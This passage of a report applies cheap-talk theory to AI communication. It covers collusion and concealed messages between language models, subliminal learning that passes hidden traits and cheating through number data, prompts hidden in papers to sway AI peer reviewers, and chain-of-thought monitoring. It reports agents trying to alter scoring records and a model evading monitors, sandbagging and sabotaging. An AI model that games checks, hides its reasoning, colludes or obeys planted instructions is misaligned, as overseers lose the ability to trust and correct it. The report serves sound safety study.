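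Cao and colleagues conclude that agents need to cooperate before a language can emerge. The self-interested agents' behaviour looks like babbling, but conflicting interests may not be the only cause. Even a biased sender can say something useful in Crawford and Sobel's model, so there may have been an informative equilibrium that the agents failed to find. They lacked the shared word meanings that help people escape babbling. Cao and colleagues also suspect that self-interested agents would do better if they met the same partner repeatedly and could punish lies.

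Competition between teams can help agents develop a shared language. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) had two agents work out an answer through questions and replies while competing against a similar team. They developed a language faster and were more accurate than agents without a rival team. The agents exchanging messages were teammates, so the competition gave neither a reason to mislead the other.

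An observer who cannot translate a code can still test whether it affects behaviour. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a measure of how much other agents' behaviour changes when one agent's channel is silenced. Removing the symbols that Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents used would have changed hardly anything.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers codes of this kind under *collusion*, meaning cooperation between agents where people want them to compete. One precaution is to make agents communicate in ordinary language, but this is not a guarantee. The report cites experiments in which language models passed each other concealed messages in innocent-looking text. Agents also do not always need messages to collude. The report cites evidence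 that pricing algorithms in the German petrol market adapted to each other in a way that raised prices. Reading every message between such algorithms might reveal nothing, because each can respond directly to the other's prices.

The report also describes a possible advantage. A person cannot show a voter what she intends, but one program could examine another's code. AI agents might therefore be able to prove things that people can only assert. Silence would then become suspicious, as it did for the manufacturers with safety certificates.

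### Language models that talk to each other

Language models already share a language, so they don't have to invent one. Researchers have started to test them in the standard games of cheap-talk theory.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) had four models play four ten-round games, with 100 pairs of players for every combination of model, game and setting. The main measure was how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. The researchers also revisited 38,400 decisions and changed the messages but kept the game history the same, to separate the effect of a message from that of everything else the players had seen.

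They conclude that cheap talk makes play more stable. But play can be stable without being honest or cooperative, as when two players betray each other in every round.

Language models may also be too ready to believe one another. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which studies models in a game of conquest, points to a conflict between a model's training as a helpful assistant and its role as a competitor, which makes models especially sensitive to what other agents do and write. A helpful assistant normally takes a user's request at face value, and it is a naive receiver if it treats a rival's messages the same way. Hammond and colleagues add that larger models may be better at deceiving smaller ones, so people who can afford only a small model might lose out when it negotiates for them.

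Some failures occur without deception. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studies how negotiating agents lose and repair a shared understanding. In each round, the agents can exchange a few messages before one of them makes a purchase.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's preference by training on text unrelated to that preference. They called this *subliminal learning*. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, mainly a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

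In one test, they told a model, the *teacher*, that it loved wolves and thought about them all the time. They then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about wolves. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

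Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, under the best settings with Qwen's usual opening instruction, it mentioned them in 50.4%. When the opening instruction in both training and testing said that the model was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

A trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both come from the same *base model*, the model that developers trained further to produce them. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Cloud and colleagues' work, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. There may be exceptions, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

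Later research suggests why a shared base matters. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. When they excluded these places from training, the effect mostly disappeared. Other researchers found that instructing the teacher to love an animal works much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to its internal activity, and that the student learns to add similar numbers to its own.

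A preference for wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internal structure can imitate those numbers by making the same internal change, which also gives it the preference. A model with a different structure would imitate the numbers in some other way.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most of these experiments use teachers that like an animal, so they can't show whether the student learns to like wolves, for example, or only to think of them more often.

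### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues used a common shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table *W*₀ as it is and trains a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two thin tables, *α* sets the size of the correction, and the *rank r* sets how complicated it can be. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 numbers to train, compared with 16 million in the full table. The effect on wolves depended heavily on the rank:

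| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

When Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the opening instruction between training and testing. A student trained with Qwen's usual instruction mentioned wolves at most 13.1% of the time when tested without an instruction. Dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

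Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their explanation may not cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how its training service adjusts those models.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a rule for treating users differently, as well as a preference for an animal, through data in which no reader could have found the rule. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered 23.5% of questions with women's names in French, and none of the questions with men's names.

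In another test, researchers adjusted a teacher model to cheat in a computer chess game that it could not win honestly. Student models trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unadjusted teacher, or from one with random adjustments, cheated in at most 7.3%.

In both tests, however, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words or symbols, not just from the ones it wrote. A person who downloads a text file doesn't get these probabilities. Ordinary text did pass on a teacher's improvement at counting letters, raising a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. All these students were trained with LoRA, so the results don't show whether the effect would hold under full training.

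### A message without a sender

These teacher models write numbers because researchers asked for them. They aren't trying to persuade anyone, and they don't choose who will train on the numbers. In cheap-talk terms, there is a message and a receiver but no sender with an aim, so subliminal learning is not manipulation in the sense used here. It would become manipulation if someone published such data to change other people's models without their knowledge. The audience would then mostly be developers who used a base model matching the teacher's.

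The message can also be a score rather than text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trains only on its own answers, which a judge model scores. The judge's hidden trait still reaches the student, although the student sees no text from the judge. When the researchers removed the difference between the scores of judges with different traits, the transfer stopped.

Examining the student can help against this, although reading the training data does not. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies what a student has picked up from the changes in its internal numbers, without using the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares students trained on several datasets for the same task. If only a minority of the datasets carry a trait, the method keeps the trait from showing in the answers, but it doesn't stop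 a student from learning it.

### Instructions for machine reviewers

Academic conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers, and some reviewers hand this work to a chatbot. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had put instructions for chatbots into their papers in a form that human readers would not notice. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers. The instructions in ten of them were to give a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The instructions in the other three listed strengths to praise and minor weaknesses to mention.

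These authors put two messages in one document. Human readers saw only the paper, while chatbots also received an instruction to praise it. Coded speech also gives two audiences different messages in the same words, but the speaker needs an insider who shares the code. Here, the hidden instruction deceives the reviewer who pastes the paper into a chatbot. This is manipulation as this report uses the term, because she acts on a recommendation without knowing that the author dictated it, and would reject it if she knew.

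How well such text works depends on the reviewer and the model. Lin cites an experiment in which it raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own test, the text made no difference when he explicitly asked for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable, while others are much more resistant.

One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit the person who set it. For instance, it could tell the chatbot to review a different paper.

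The defence also has a statistical problem. An instruction to praise the paper is a poor way to detect chatbots, even if chatbots usually obey it, because people write favourable reviews too. Suppose that 10% of reviewers use a chatbot, which obeys the instruction 90% of the time, and that 30% of human reviewers like the paper. A favourable review then has only a 25% chance of coming from a chatbot. If the instruction had instead asked for an odd phrase that a human would write once in 10,000 reviews, a review containing the phrase would have a 99.9% chance of coming from a chatbot.

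### How conferences responded

Conferences began to check for such instructions. According to *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), one conference rejected a paper for scientific misconduct although its rules did not explicitly forbid the practice. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had already banned it.

In 2026, ICML's organisers used the same idea against reviewers. They put text for chatbots into every submitted paper to find reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These papers belonged to 398 reviewers who had broken the AI rules.

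The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that NeurIPS, another large conference, did something similar. Atito, who found the hidden text in the conference's version of her own paper, calls the practice a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, calls it "viable and feasible" and says it identified hundreds of reviewers. The organisers' text, unlike the text authors hide, doesn't help a paper get accepted. But it works only on reviewers who don't notice it, so it will probably catch fewer people each year.

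Authors can also write for machine reviewers openly. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Even a conference that bans instructions to a chatbot can hardly ban authors from improving their prose. Lin thinks a complete ban on AI reviewing is also impractical. He prefers controlled use, as at AAAI, another AI conference, which gives every paper an official AI review without a score alongside the human reviews.

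### The overseer as a second audience

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Their developers can read it to look for signs of bad behaviour. One interpretation is that the person reading it is a second audience in Farrell and Gibbons's sense, though none of the researchers discussed here puts it in these terms.

The first audience is the model itself, which uses its written reasoning to work out what to do next. Suppose an accurate account of its plan improves the result by 3 on a hard task and by 0.5 on an easy one that the model can manage without notes. Suppose also that the plan breaks a rule, and that the result drops by 2 if an overseer reads about it. On the hard task, the accurate account still improves the result by 3 − 2 = 1, so training that rewards results would favour it. On the easy task, the account changes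 the result by 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so training would favour leaving the plan out. The model's need to reason in writing therefore disciplines what the overseer reads on the hard task, because the account has to be accurate to be useful. On the easy task, the overseer's presence subverts the reasoning, and the model writes it for the overseer.

OpenAI's agents behaved rather like this in July. Their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them if they had got the right answer in the wrong way. OpenAI had not built such a check. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed interest in altering this record, and about 7% managed to alter parts of it, though METR saw only small tests. Yet the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, where they discussed all this openly.

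METR isn't sure why. One possibility it mentions is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on what they write in their reasoning, so they may not have learned to treat it as something a scorer reads. If so, the reasoning stayed informative because it didn't affect the models' scores.

OpenAI has not always kept to this. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how OpenAI discovered that the models assigning rewards could see the reasoning in some of its training. OpenAI argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with its analysis.

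### Whether reading the reasoning still works

The July incident is good evidence that inspection is useful. The investigators worked out what hundreds of agents had done and why, largely because the agents had written it down. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that, according to OpenAI, monitoring has also helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its new model GPT-6 Astra, reports no sign that Astra conceals its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. We would expect this from the example above, since a model that has to write its plan down can't easily hide it.

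But the same document says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can evade monitoring, but not whether it would do so without being told to.

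As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing anything down, so more tasks become easy in the sense of the example. A monitor that works well today may therefore miss more next year, even if nobody trains a model to hide anything.

Monitoring also has to happen in time to prevent harm. Expert reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) questioned companies' reliance on reading their models' reasoning because "detection is not prevention". METR's investigators read the agents' messages weeks after the attack. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever customers use it with tools, as an additional protection.

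A monitor's results are harder to interpret when a model's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose that Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of them, and that it flagged Astra in 40. If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, Astra misbehaved in 50 tasks, half as many as Sol. If it now catches only 40%, Astra misbehaved in 100, the same number as Sol. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, and a monitor that sees actions as well as reasoning may not have lost that much accuracy. But the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor missed more, and OpenAI says that it needs ways to audit a model that go beyond reading its reasoning.
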